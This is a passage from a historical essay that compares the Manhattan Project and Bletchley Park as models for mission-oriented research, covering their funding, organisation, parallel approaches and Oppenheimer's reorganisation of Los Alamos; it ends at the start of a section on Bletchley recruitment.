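# The Manhattan Project and Bletchley Park as Models for Mission-Oriented Research

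## What mission-oriented research is and why two wartime programmes became its model

Mission-oriented research is publicly funded research directed at a stated practical goal chosen by the sponsor, such as producing a vaccine or a weapon. It is usually contrasted with research whose topics scientists choose themselves, often with no practical use in mind. When politicians want a hard problem solved quickly, they tend to cite either the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, or Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers read German military messages during the same war.

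Economists define mission-oriented research in slightly different ways. *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) describes it as programmes that pursue specific objectives in support of a government's goals. Mazzucato, in *Mission-oriented innovation policies*, uses the economist Henry Ergas's phrase "big science deployed to meet big problems". The term has also lost some of its meaning as it has become fashionable. The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* notes the lack of a clear definition and the risk of "mission-washing".

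Malaria research in the 1940s is a clear case of a mission. American commanders needed to keep soldiers fit for duty in the tropics, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that ran most of the country's civilian war research, paid for the search for drugs. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, count the malaria treatment chloroquine among the results. The sponsor chose the problem, and chemists and doctors looked for an answer. By contrast, nobody had commissioned a bomb or a power station from Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two radiochemists in Berlin. In 1938 they were bombarding uranium with neutrons to find out what it turned into, and they found that the nucleus had split in two.

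In practice the two often exist within one agency. The US National Institutes of Health has a mission to improve health, yet Foray and colleagues describe a long dispute over how it should spend its money. Members of Congress and patient lobbies have pressed for work aimed at particular treatments. Biomedical scientists, who have mostly run the agency, reply that nobody can cure a disease they do not understand.

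The best-known statement of the scientists' side is *Science, the Endless Frontier*, by Vannevar Bush, who had directed OSRD. President Roosevelt had written to Bush in November 1944 that he saw no reason why the lessons of the wartime effort could not be used in peacetime. Bush replied with the report in July 1945, and the National Science Foundation (2023) has reissued it. He agreed that many of the lessons would carry over, and that government was well suited to coordinating broad programmes on problems of national importance. But he wanted "caution in carrying over the methods which work in wartime", and he thought that progress on a broad front came from people following their own curiosity. The peacetime agencies largely followed his view. Gross and Sampat contrast OSRD, where the armed services' needs set the priorities, with the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes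 of Health, where investigators propose most of the projects.

### The two programmes

The Manhattan Project set out to build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war. American work on uranium began on a small scale after Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939. The full-scale effort began in 1942, when the US Army Corps of Engineers took over and put Brigadier General Leslie Groves in charge. *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), puts the peak workforce at 130,000 and spending by the end of the war at $2.2 billion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a similar estimate of spending up to August 1945, about $20 billion in 1996 dollars. Because workers came and went, the total number who worked on the project was much higher than the peak, over 500,000 according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose figure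 appears in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* The project tested its first device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircrews dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, killing many tens of thousands of people, most of them civilians. Japan surrendered on 14 August.

Bletchley Park was a country house north-west of London. The Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), the Foreign Office's codebreaking agency, moved there in August 1939 to read enemy communications. Its staff grew from perhaps two hundred to between nine and ten thousand by early 1945, most of them women. For much of the war its codebreakers read German air force, army and naval messages, many of them soon enough for commanders to act on. From 1944 they also used Colossus, an early electronic computer, against the German high command's teleprinter cipher.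 Unlike Groves's staff, who had to make a bomb work once, the codebreakers faced new settings every day, on dozens of separate radio networks, until Germany surrendered.

### Fission and Enigma in outline

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus after a neutron strikes it. A uranium nucleus that splits releases a great deal of energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough suitable material is packed closely together, this becomes a chain reaction, which can run slowly in a reactor or all at once in a bomb.

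The difficulty was obtaining "suitable material". Natural uranium is over 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Uranium-235, which can, makes up about 0.7 per cent. The two forms behave identically in chemical reactions, so they cannot be separated chemically, and a uranium-235 atom is lighter by only three neutrons, or about one part in eighty. In 1940 no one had a proven way of separating them in quantity. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist at Berkeley, opened a second route in 1941 when he identified plutonium. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium after it absorbs a neutron in a reactor, and because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it. That route needed chemical plants to process highly radioactive fuel, and large reactors at a time when none existed. The first reactor chain reaction came in December 1942.

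The basic physics was public before the war began, and most of the work was industrial. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Wellerstein (2013) estimates that Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which made the material for the bomb, received around 80 per cent of the money. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the famous physicists designed the bomb, received 4 per cent.

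Enigma was a portable cipher machine resembling a typewriter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, then through three wired rotors, then back by another path, and lit a lamp under the enciphered letter. A rotor turned at every keystroke, so typing the same letter twice usually gave two different results. A recipient whose machine had the same starting settings typed in the cipher text and read off the German. Secrecy depended on these settings, which normally changed daily. The army and air force machine, which used ten plugboard cables and three rotors chosen from a set of five, had about 159 million million million possible settings. Here too the wartime staff started from an earlier discovery by others. Polish mathematicians had worked out the internal wiring in the 1930s and shared what they knew with the British and French in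 July 1939.

To find the day's settings, the codebreakers usually needed a crib, a guess at part of a message's plain text. German operators sent many routine messages, such as weather reports that opened with the same words each morning. Enigma also had a flaw: it could never encipher a letter as itself. A codebreaker could therefore slide the guessed words along under the cipher text and rule out every position where the same letter stood above and below.

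The bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed and Gordon Welchman improved, then searched for the rotor order and rotor position that could have turned the crib into the cipher text. There were 60 possible orders and 17,576 positions for each, a little over a million combinations. At each one, the bombe tested assumptions about which letters the plugboard joined by following their consequences round the circuit. An assumption was false if it implied that a letter was joined to two different partners, and if every assumption failed, the rotor position was ruled out. This avoided trying the plugboard settings one by one, and the plugboard accounted for nearly all of the enormous number of possible Enigma settings. Staff checked the few remaining positions by hand. If the crib was wrong, the whole run was wasted.

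### "A new Manhattan Project"

Wellerstein searched for "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project" in the American English section of Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words occur in a very large collection of scanned books. Both phrases were rare during the Cold War and became more common only after the fall of the Soviet Union. These counts do not distinguish people who wanted such a project from people who were tired of hearing about one, and they do not explain the timing. Perhaps people still associated the name with bombs more than with management while the arms race lasted.

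Officials had copied the Manhattan Project's organisation well before the slogan spread. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* calls the project the organisational model for American "big science" in the second half of the twentieth century. People also used the analogy occasionally. Gross and Sampat note that advocates of the Apollo moon programme and the War on Cancer cited the Manhattan Project more than fifty years ago.

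Calls for a new Manhattan Project became frequent from the late 1990s. Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, trace the climate version to a 1998 article by Michaelson, followed by several academics in 2005 and 2006 and then by politicians. Gross and Sampat cite a 2008 call for a clean-energy project, a 2020 report on artificial intelligence from the House Armed Services Committee, and a memorandum that Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, sent to the coronavirus task force early in 2020. Navarro's call was taken up in May 2020, when the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine programme, which Gross and Sampat describe as explicitly modelled on the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein, who had set up an alert for the phrase, was getting a new instance almost every week by 2013. His list includes cancer, AIDS, fusion power, nutritional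 supplements and protecting Manhattan itself from the sea. He also notes that nobody could have called publicly for the original project, because it was secret.

Bletchley Park could not become a slogan for decades because its veterans kept silent. Most English-speaking readers first learned what had happened there from F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, when the Manhattan Project had already been famous for 29 years. The British government has since made use of Bletchley's fame, and chose the house as the venue for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

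### Four claims in one phrase

Gross and Sampat ask what the Manhattan Project metaphor entails beyond urgency and a lot of research money. The metaphor usually implies that large budgets, gathering talent in one place, central direction and urgency all help. A person can believe any one of these claims without the others, and each would lead a government to do something different.

The wartime case for large budgets is strong where the obstacle is something expensive to build. Money let Groves invest hundreds of millions of dollars in unproven processes and pursue uranium and plutonium at the same time. Funding several rival methods because nobody knows which will work is known as parallel approaches. The case for large budgets is harder to draw from Bletchley Park, which changed the war with less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

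Los Alamos is the most familiar example of gathering talent in one place, and bringing so many good physicists there probably sped up the design of the bomb. But it was one site among several. Researchers at Berkeley discovered plutonium, and a team in Chicago built the first reactor. According to Gross and Sampat, OSRD did much of its work in universities' own laboratories to avoid uprooting their staff.

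"Central direction" is the most ambiguous of the four, because it can mean choosing the goal, choosing the method, or both. British radar shows why the difference matters. According to the Manhattan Institute's *The Science Before the War*, the Air Ministry wanted a death ray in 1935 and offered a thousand pounds for one that could kill a sheep at a hundred yards. Officials consulted Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio engineer, who asked his assistant Arnold Wilkins to calculate how much radio energy it would take to heat eight pints of water, roughly the blood in a human body, to a dangerous temperature at one kilometre. The amount was far out of reach. Wilkins suggested bouncing radio waves off aircraft to locate them instead. The ministry had a real need but had chosen a method that could not work, and it funded his alternative.

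Urgency is the wartime condition that a peacetime government can do least to reproduce, because it can match a budget but cannot create a common enemy. Gross and Sampat quote two OSRD insiders, Harvard president James Conant and agency historian Irvin Stewart, who both thought the war itself made the best scientists available and willing to cooperate. Wellerstein would accept a new Manhattan Project only against a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb had seemed. People in a hurry must also work with the science they already have. Bush credited the medical advances of the war to a large backlog of earlier basic research, and the Manhattan Institute essay makes the same argument for the bomb, radar and the computer. On that view, a project's timing matters as much as its design. The Manhattan Project could not have built a bomb in 1930, even with the same money and the same general, because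 nobody had discovered fission.

Both programmes were urgent, centrally sponsored and generously funded by the standards of their fields, and both brought talented people together, so neither alone can show which of these factors caused its success. They are also famous because they succeeded. Wellerstein remarks that people seldom invoke the War on Cancer as a model because cancer still kills, even though many cancers are now treatable. Foss similarly complains in *Grand Challenges, Pasteur's Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem* that people who generalise from Apollo overlook the features that made it unusual.

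Going further requires several kinds of evidence. Organisational histories such as Fehner and Gosling's establish who decided what, when, and at what cost. But each follows one programme to its end, so it cannot show what a smaller or looser one would have done. Participants' testimony supplies the motives and daily habits that official files leave out, but it comes from people with a stake in the story. Conant helped to run the agency whose cohesion he praised in 1947, and most accounts by Bletchley veterans date from thirty years or more after the events. Contract records are harder to embellish. OSRD signed more than 2,200 research contracts, which show where the money went and whether rival teams worked on the same problem. Because contracts only promise work, they reveal little about its quality.

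Statistical studies come closest to showing cause and effect, because they compare places or fields that received a great deal of wartime money with others that received little. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, report decades of faster growth in invention, new firms and jobs in the regions most involved in war research. This does not show whether the way OSRD worked got radar to the fleet any sooner. Peacetime missions offer the best chance of separating the four claims, since each lacked at least one of the wartime ingredients. However, there are only a handful of them, and they differ in many ways, so the conclusions depend heavily on the judgement of whoever compares them. Recent AI programmes bear most directly on the present-day question, but they are very new, and AI safety research has no agreed test of success comparable to a bomb exploding or a decrypted message reading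 as German.

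## The Manhattan Project: organisation, money and changes of plan

Roosevelt responded to Einstein's letter by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. Its civilian and military members first met on 21 October 1939. On 1 November they recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, mainly for Columbia University, where the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were trying to start a slow chain reaction. The first government money, $6,000, followed in February 1940. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a short history for the Department of Energy, private foundations still paid for most uranium research in American universities, and Fermi thought a bomb was unlikely.

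In June 1940 Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a body of scientists that became part of OSRD a year later. The NDRC took over the uranium work, and Bush removed the military members from the uranium committee. Because the NDRC had its own funds, Briggs no longer depended on the armed services for money. That autumn the NDRC signed contracts with several universities and two federal agencies, starting with measurements of the basic constants of fission. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether so remote a prospect deserved defence money.

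### Three reviews and a British report

Bush dealt with the disagreement by asking for an outside opinion. In the spring of 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, under the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton, reviewed the programme. It reported on 17 May that with more money the programme could produce radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943, a power source for ships in three or four years, and a bomb later, certainly not before 1945. One member, Ernest Lawrence, ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley and had been lobbying for faster uranium work since early that year, so not all the reviewers fit Gross and Sampat's description of them as physicists who were not deeply involved in fission research.

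The committee recommended a much larger effort, and Briggs used its report to ask for three times as much money. Even then the programme cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. Bush was disappointed, because he wanted to know whether uranium could matter in a war the United States might soon join. He had the committee re-formed to study the engineering, and in July it again said it could promise no immediate applications.

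A few days later Bush received a draft report from London, in which a British group code-named the MAUD Committee concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in roughly two years. The Americans had still been asking whether uranium research was promising. The committee was wrong, or at least too confident, about how to separate the uranium-235. It wanted to rely entirely on gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a porous barrier, and it dismissed several alternatives, three of which later supplied material for American bombs.

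Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, and to discuss construction with the Army, but not to start production without further permission. This was less than the decision to build the bomb, which is how historians often treat the meeting. A third report from Compton's committee, in November, broadly confirmed the British conclusions and estimated that separating enough uranium would cost between $50 million and $100 million. Roosevelt returned it on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, with a handwritten "OK" and a suggestion that Bush keep it in his own safe. Gosling concludes that no single decision created the project, and this sequence supports that conclusion, since each approval committed the government to a little more than the one before.

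By then Bush already planned to hand the work over. At a meeting in December 1941 he estimated that pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars and proposed that the Army take charge when full-scale construction began, according to the physicist Henry Smyth in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, published in August 1945. Two days after a high-level conference endorsed the new arrangements, James Conant told the uranium group, now a section of OSRD, that only the military value of a bomb justified an all-out effort.

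### Five routes to bomb material

Through the first half of 1942 OSRD paid for research on five ways of making the explosive. Three of them separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. At Columbia, Harold Urey's programme covered gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. At Berkeley, Lawrence sent a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, and collected the two streams separately. The other two routes made plutonium in a reactor, or "pile", and differed in the material that slowed the neutrons down: graphite in one, heavy water in the other. Compton ran the pile work at the University of Chicago. (Gosling counts four routes by treating the piles as one.)

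In May 1942 Bush asked Conant and the section leaders to recommend which methods of producing fissile material to pursue, regardless of cost. They could not choose, so they recommended taking every method to the pilot-plant stage and planning full production for all of them. One reason to pursue several methods at once is that it raises the chance that at least one will work in time. If each of three methods has an even chance and their difficulties are unrelated, a sponsor who backs one fails half the time, while a sponsor who backs all three fails one time in eight. Backing several methods does not protect against a problem they share. If the physicists had underestimated how much material a bomb needed, every plant would have been too small.

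The argument also depends on how much harm a delay would do. Trying the methods one at a time would have been much cheaper and, in peacetime, probably wiser. But nobody in Washington knew in 1942 that the German programme was making little progress, and the section leaders feared that a few months might decide the war.

That summer the Corps of Engineers received about 60 per cent of the proposed 1943 budget, or $54 million, and OSRD kept about $30 million for university research and pilot-plant studies. The Army's part began badly. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once, and nobody had the authority to settle disputes between the Army and OSRD. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. He acted to obtain the site and secured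 a better priority rating for materials within two days.

Groves had promised decisions by the end of the year. On 12 November, on his and Conant's recommendations, the project's new governing committee cancelled the centrifuge, whose prototypes kept breaking under vibration. It decided to build full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the graphite pile without building pilot plants first. It made heavy water a backup in case graphite proved poor at slowing neutrons.

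None of the three surviving routes had produced a useful quantity of fissile material. The Columbia group had not yet separated any uranium-235, and nobody knew how to make a barrier that would resist corrosion and still have millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Lawrence's machines had produced enriched samples, but the reviewers Groves sent round the laboratories that month doubted that the machines could ever supply enough for a weapon. No pile had yet run. DuPont, the chemical company Groves wanted for the plutonium work, thought mass production by 1945 possible but unlikely. On 1 December 1942 Groves told DuPont to begin design and construction. Fermi's pile in Chicago achieved its chain reaction the next day, at half a watt, a power at which it would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

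Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December, on the basis of a report that budgeted $500 million. OSRD transferred its remaining fission contracts to the Army on 1 May 1943. It had signed over 100 fission contracts, with nearly 50 contractors, for a total of $19 million. This was a large sum for wartime science, not far below the $28 million that OSRD had spent on radar by that spring, but it was about 1 per cent of what the bomb project had cost by the end of 1945. In August 1944, the most expensive month, the Army spent $19 million in under six days.

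### Who could decide what

The Top Policy Group set broad policy for the project and answered to Roosevelt. Its members were Bush, Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. The Military Policy Committee, which met in November 1942, had members from the Army, the Navy and OSRD. Bush had wanted it partly so that scientists would have a say in decisions after the Army took over. Groves usually brought it a proposal of his own.

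Below that level Groves had more or less a free hand. He chose sites and contractors, set deadlines, and decided what each worker was allowed to know, a policy many scientists resented. In January 1943 he told the contractors for the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge that the first "racetrack", an oval of 96 vacuum tanks between giant magnets, must be running by 1 July. Lawrence's staff were still changing the design of the tanks. The contractors thought the date impossible, and the first racetrack did not start up until the autumn. But the deadline forced everyone to stop improving the design and begin building, and Groves approved a final version in March.

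The university laboratories lost the most authority. Berkeley and Columbia supplied data and prototypes to firms that built and ran the plants. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant and Tennessee Eastman operated it, with equipment from Westinghouse, General Electric and others. Chicago's scientists had hoped to keep control of the piles they had invented and were unhappy to learn that a private company would build them. Gross and Sampat cite the historian Richard Hewlett, who wrote that Groves at once turned the OSRD research groups into "an engineering and production effort".

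The Chicago scientists did keep the power to approve every feature of the design, because DuPont would not accept responsibility for it. *X10 Research Part 2*, a volume of the Army's internal history on the plutonium pilot plant, sets out the terms of DuPont's contract. DuPont worked without profit, and the government paid every cost and owned the patents. DuPont could limit its risk in an unfamiliar field by leaving the physics to others, and the Army accepted a shared veto over the design in return for DuPont's engineers.

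Robert Oppenheimer directed only Los Alamos, which opened in the spring of 1943. Groves had planned to make its scientists Army officers, but several physicists refused to come on those terms, and the laboratory stayed civilian, with the University of California as its contractor. Oppenheimer had no formal authority over the production plants, but his estimates of how much material a bomb would need determined how large they had to be. In July 1943 he told Groves that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously calculated. Lawrence used the news to argue for more racetracks, and Groves doubled the size of the electromagnetic complex.

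### Money, materials and people

The best cost records come from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's *The New World* (1962), the first volume of the Atomic Energy Commission's own history. Hewlett was the Commission's chief historian and worked from classified files. The President and the Bomb, an online guide to the literature, advises readers in its entry *Hewlett and Anderson 1962* to treat the book as a "first draft", because Commission officials could change the text. This calls for more care with the book's judgements than with its cost figures. Brookings took its breakdown of costs by site from the book's appendix.

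| Site or purpose | Spending to end of 1945, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | 1,188 | 63% |
| – gaseous diffusion plant (K-25) | 512 | 27% |
| – electromagnetic plant (Y-12) | 478 | 25% |
| – thermal diffusion plant (S-50) | 16 | 1% |
| – headquarters, utilities and laboratories | 183 | 10% |
| Hanford plutonium works | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium, graphite and other materials | 103 | 5% |
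| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945, according to Hewlett and Anderson's monthly figures, which Groves's biographer Stan Norris copied out beneath one of Wellerstein's articles. Gosling gives the familiar $2.2 billion as the cost to the end of the war, but the monthly figures reach $2.19 billion only in December 1946. Los Alamos cost $74 million, about a seventh as much as the gaseous diffusion plant, and half of that $74 million went on buildings and equipment. Los Alamos and all the separate research and development spending together made up about 8 per cent of the project's cost.

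As long as the White House supported him, Groves could spend on this scale because hardly anyone else could stop him. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 allowed wartime agencies to sign contracts without competitive bidding. The War Department included the project's funding in its general appropriations, and Stimson briefed no leaders of Congress until 1944, and then only a few. Secrecy irritated the scientists, but it spared Groves the arguments over jobs, districts and costs that normally come with a large public building programme.

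Materials were harder to get, because every weapons programme was competing for the same steel and copper. The War Production Board rationed them by giving each order a priority rating, with AAA the highest. Another volume of the Army's internal history, *General Priorities Program*, lists AAA, AA-1 and AA-2X ratings for the project, exceptions to two of the Board's directives, and priorities staff at every level from a Washington liaison office down to the contractors. Groves recalled in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that he won the right to issue AAA ratings by threatening to tell Roosevelt that the Board would not cooperate. When there was not enough copper for the magnet coils of the electromagnetic plant, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind them.

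Some accounts have also exaggerated the project's scale. Gosling repeats the claim that Oak Ridge used a seventh of all the electricity generated in the country. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, cites the physicist Cameron Reed's examination of electricity records, which puts the figure nearer 0.9 per cent.

Groves had much less power over workers. The project grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 employees in June 1944, according to an internal personnel report reproduced in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). But people kept leaving. About a fifth of Hanford's construction workforce turned over every month, and three people resigned for every one the contractors dismissed. They left because of illness, bad working conditions, sick relatives or better jobs. The Army drafted others, since a job on the project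 did not by itself protect a man from conscription. By the end of 1946 contractors had made about 610,000 hires. At most a couple of thousand people worked at Los Alamos at any one time.

### Rivals become stages

Skipping the pilot plants saved time at first but led to delays later. When Tennessee Eastman's operators started the first electromagnetic racetrack in late 1943, its vacuum tanks leaked, the magnets pulled them out of line, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the coils. Groves shut it down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second racetrack did little better. The first four did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

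Gaseous diffusion was in worse trouble, because construction of the enormous building at Oak Ridge had begun before the barrier it needed existed. In the summer of 1943 the managers gave up hope of getting weapon-grade uranium from the method and decided to use it only to make partly enriched material for the racetracks. By the middle of 1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, wanted to abandon it. If the Americans had followed the MAUD Committee's advice and backed it alone, they would probably not have had a bomb in 1945. OSRD's uranium executives also briefly considered relying entirely on Lawrence's method, which would have left the project dependent on the racetracks, but Conant talked them out of it.

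The rescue came partly from liquid thermal diffusion, a method that Briggs's committee had dismissed in 1940. Uranium is held in a tall pipe, hot on one side and cold on the other, and the lighter atoms slowly collect at the top. The physicist Philip Abelson carried on with the method for the Navy, which wanted nuclear power for submarines and which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. Groves had lost track of the work until Oppenheimer wrote to him about it in April 1944. Groves then ordered a larger copy of Abelson's plant at Oak Ridge, with 2,142 columns instead of 100, and gave the contractor ninety days to build it. It ran on steam from the power station built for the gaseous diffusion plant and cost $16 million, under 1 per cent of the project's total cost.

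Uranium for the Hiroshima bomb passed through all three kinds of plant, none of which could have produced it in time alone. Thermal diffusion enriched it slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the racetracks completed the enrichment.

The management scholar Sylvain Lenfle, in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011), starts from a textbook distinction. Managers can try several solutions at once and keep the best, or work on one and learn from its failures. Groves's managers did both, adding options late, combining methods that had begun as competitors, and changing what each plant was for. Lenfle and Christoph Loch had argued in *Lost Roots* (2010) that the standard modern method, in which managers fix the goal, plan the phases and control against the plan, would have ruled out much of what Groves did. Lenfle's evidence is one project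 that succeeded, so it cannot show how often such flexibility wastes money. There was waste in the Manhattan Project too. The Army closed the first-stage racetracks within weeks of Japan's surrender because gaseous diffusion, once it worked, was much cheaper to run.

The Manhattan Project had dropped thermal diffusion, which survived because a second sponsor with a different goal kept funding Abelson's work on it. A single director who had cut duplicate research in 1942 would have ended that work.

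### Los Alamos in 1944

The plutonium programme ran into a crisis over the design of the bomb. The laboratory first planned to use a gun for both uranium and plutonium, firing one piece of the material into another to make a mass large enough to explode. The pieces have to come together before a stray neutron starts the chain reaction, or the bomb blows itself apart with a small fraction of its power. Early samples of plutonium, made in Berkeley's cyclotron, suggested that a very fast gun would be quick enough.

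In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos tested the first plutonium made in a reactor. Longer exposure to neutrons had turned some of it into plutonium-240, a heavier form that splits spontaneously and constantly gives off neutrons. A gun would bring the pieces of plutonium together too slowly to stop these neutrons from setting off the chain reaction early. By July Oppenheimer, Groves and Conant had accepted that the plutonium gun had to be abandoned. Thousands of workers at Hanford were by then building a complex to produce plutonium, for which there was no longer a workable bomb design.

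The samples had come from the pilot plant at Oak Ridge that DuPont built under Chicago's supervision. OSRD's executives had recommended skipping the pilot stage, as they did for the uranium plants, but DuPont began building an intermediate pile in February 1943 and handed it over in October. Without that pile, Segrè would have had no reactor plutonium to test until Hanford began deliveries in early 1945, and the laboratory would have learned of the problem with only months left. Skipping pilot plants was a sound way to save time on uranium, where engineers could fix the leaks and short circuits on the spot, but it would have been disastrous for plutonium because the fault was in the material itself.

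Two options remained. One was to remove the plutonium-240, but that would have required another electromagnetic plant for an even harder separation, and there was no time to build one. The other was implosion, which meant surrounding a ball of plutonium with explosives and squeezing it so quickly and evenly that it became dense enough to explode. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had proposed this in 1943 and worked on it with a small group while most of the ordnance staff concentrated on the gun. The mathematician John von Neumann's interest had won the idea more support that autumn, but when the gun failed, nobody had yet produced a compression even enough for a bomb.

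In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory. Until then its divisions had mostly followed the academic disciplines, with one each for theory, experimental physics, and chemistry and metallurgy, and another for ordnance. He created two new divisions organised around the implosion bomb. Robert Bacher, an experimental physicist, led the work on its physics, and George Kistiakowsky, a chemist, led the work on its explosives. Oppenheimer staffed them by moving people out of their old groups, and he replaced the laboratory's single governing board with separate boards for administrative and technical matters. A smaller team finished the uranium gun, whose design still worked.

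The laboratory then used parallel approaches on a small scale. Nobody could see inside an implosion, so several groups developed different ways of measuring one, using X-rays, high-speed cameras, magnetic fields, electrical contacts and a radioactive source at the centre of the ball. No single method was good enough, but each gave a partial check on the others. At the end of February 1945 Groves and Oppenheimer chose one design and stopped work on most alternatives. They chose a conservative version with a nearly solid core, which was less efficient than others but more likely to work. The laboratory tested it in New Mexico about a year after abandoning the gun design for plutonium.

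*Critical Assembly* (Hoddeson et al., 1993), the standard technical history of Los Alamos, concludes that the scientists succeeded by giving up some of the habits of academic physics. With no time to understand implosion fully, they relied on rough models, repeated trials and overlapping methods, and worked beside machinists, explosives experts and soldiers. *Manhattan* (Jones, 1985), the Army's official history, likewise places engineers and military technical experts at the laboratory alongside the physicists from early 1943. The reorganisation was possible because Oppenheimer could move people at once and Groves paid for whatever they asked for. A laboratory of independent professors with their own grants could not have reorganised in a month.

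Oppenheimer's charismatic authority, meaning authority that rests on a leader's personal qualities rather than on rules or office, may help explain why the scientists agreed to move. The sociologist Charles Thorpe and the historian Steven Shapin apply this idea to him in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (2000). Los Alamos was partly a university department and partly an army post. Scientists arrived without a shared idea of what kind of place it was, and its formal rules settled few of their arguments. Colleagues remembered Oppenheimer as the person who understood everyone's problem and turned up when it mattered, and they learned from his example how to behave. Thorpe and Shapin treat this charisma as something the staff created together, by the way they talked about him and deferred to him.

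Their material is mostly recollection, much of it from people who had watched the government strip Oppenheimer of his security clearance in 1954 and had reason to remember him warmly. Even so, the claim explains something that an organisation chart cannot. It is discouraging for anyone who hopes to copy the laboratory, because a government can reproduce the boards and the budget but has no procedure for finding such a director. Groves chose Oppenheimer against advice. Oppenheimer had never run anything large and, unlike several of the people he would direct, had no Nobel Prize.

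### A gathering of scientists or a building project?

Wellerstein thinks the public remembers the Manhattan Project wrongly, as mainly the work of scientists. Nearly three quarters of the money went on plant rather than operations, so the result looks more like a new industry than an experiment. Oppenheimer made a similar point to Congress in 1945, saying that without scientists there would have been no bomb, "but if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had warned before the war that a bomb would take the efforts of a whole nation. When he saw the project, he told the physicist Edward Teller that the Americans had turned their country into a factory.

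Wellerstein argues that the physicists became famous because reporters and later writers relied on Smyth's official account of August 1945, which emphasised physics. Physics was the part least worth hiding, and foreign scientists already knew much of it. Smyth left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants because those were the details that needed to stay secret.

But the $74 million budget for Los Alamos is a poor guide to how much the project depended on the laboratory, because spending shows what was expensive, which was not necessarily what was scarce. Groves could hire another construction company, and often did, but he could not have hired another physicist of Fermi's ability. The plants also depended on scientific judgement. The government committed itself to building them only after British physicists had worked out how little uranium a bomb needed, and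 Hanford's plutonium would have been useless without the small group that had kept working on implosion.

Germany is Wellerstein's strongest evidence for the importance of industry. German scientists were behind the Americans in 1942 and wrong on several points, but he argues that even a perfect understanding would not have helped, since their government never started an industrial programme. This is a persuasive explanation of why there was no German bomb, but it is less clear that it separates science from industry, because governments decide whether to build based on what scientists tell them. American officials received a confident estimate in 1941 that included a date, and the German authorities never received one like it.

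The Soviet project comes closer to a test, because Soviet spies had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists could avoid much of the uncertainty Los Alamos had faced, and they knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Yet Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project employed about 600,000 people, almost the same as the total number of American hires. Knowing the design seems to have saved the Soviets a good deal of research but very little construction.

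## Bletchley Park: recruitment, division of labour and reorganisation

GC&CS spent far less than the Manhattan Project, and its greatest shortage in September 1939 was of people. Its head, Commander Alastair Denniston, had found many of his senior staff through friends at Oxford and Cambridge.

### "The type required"

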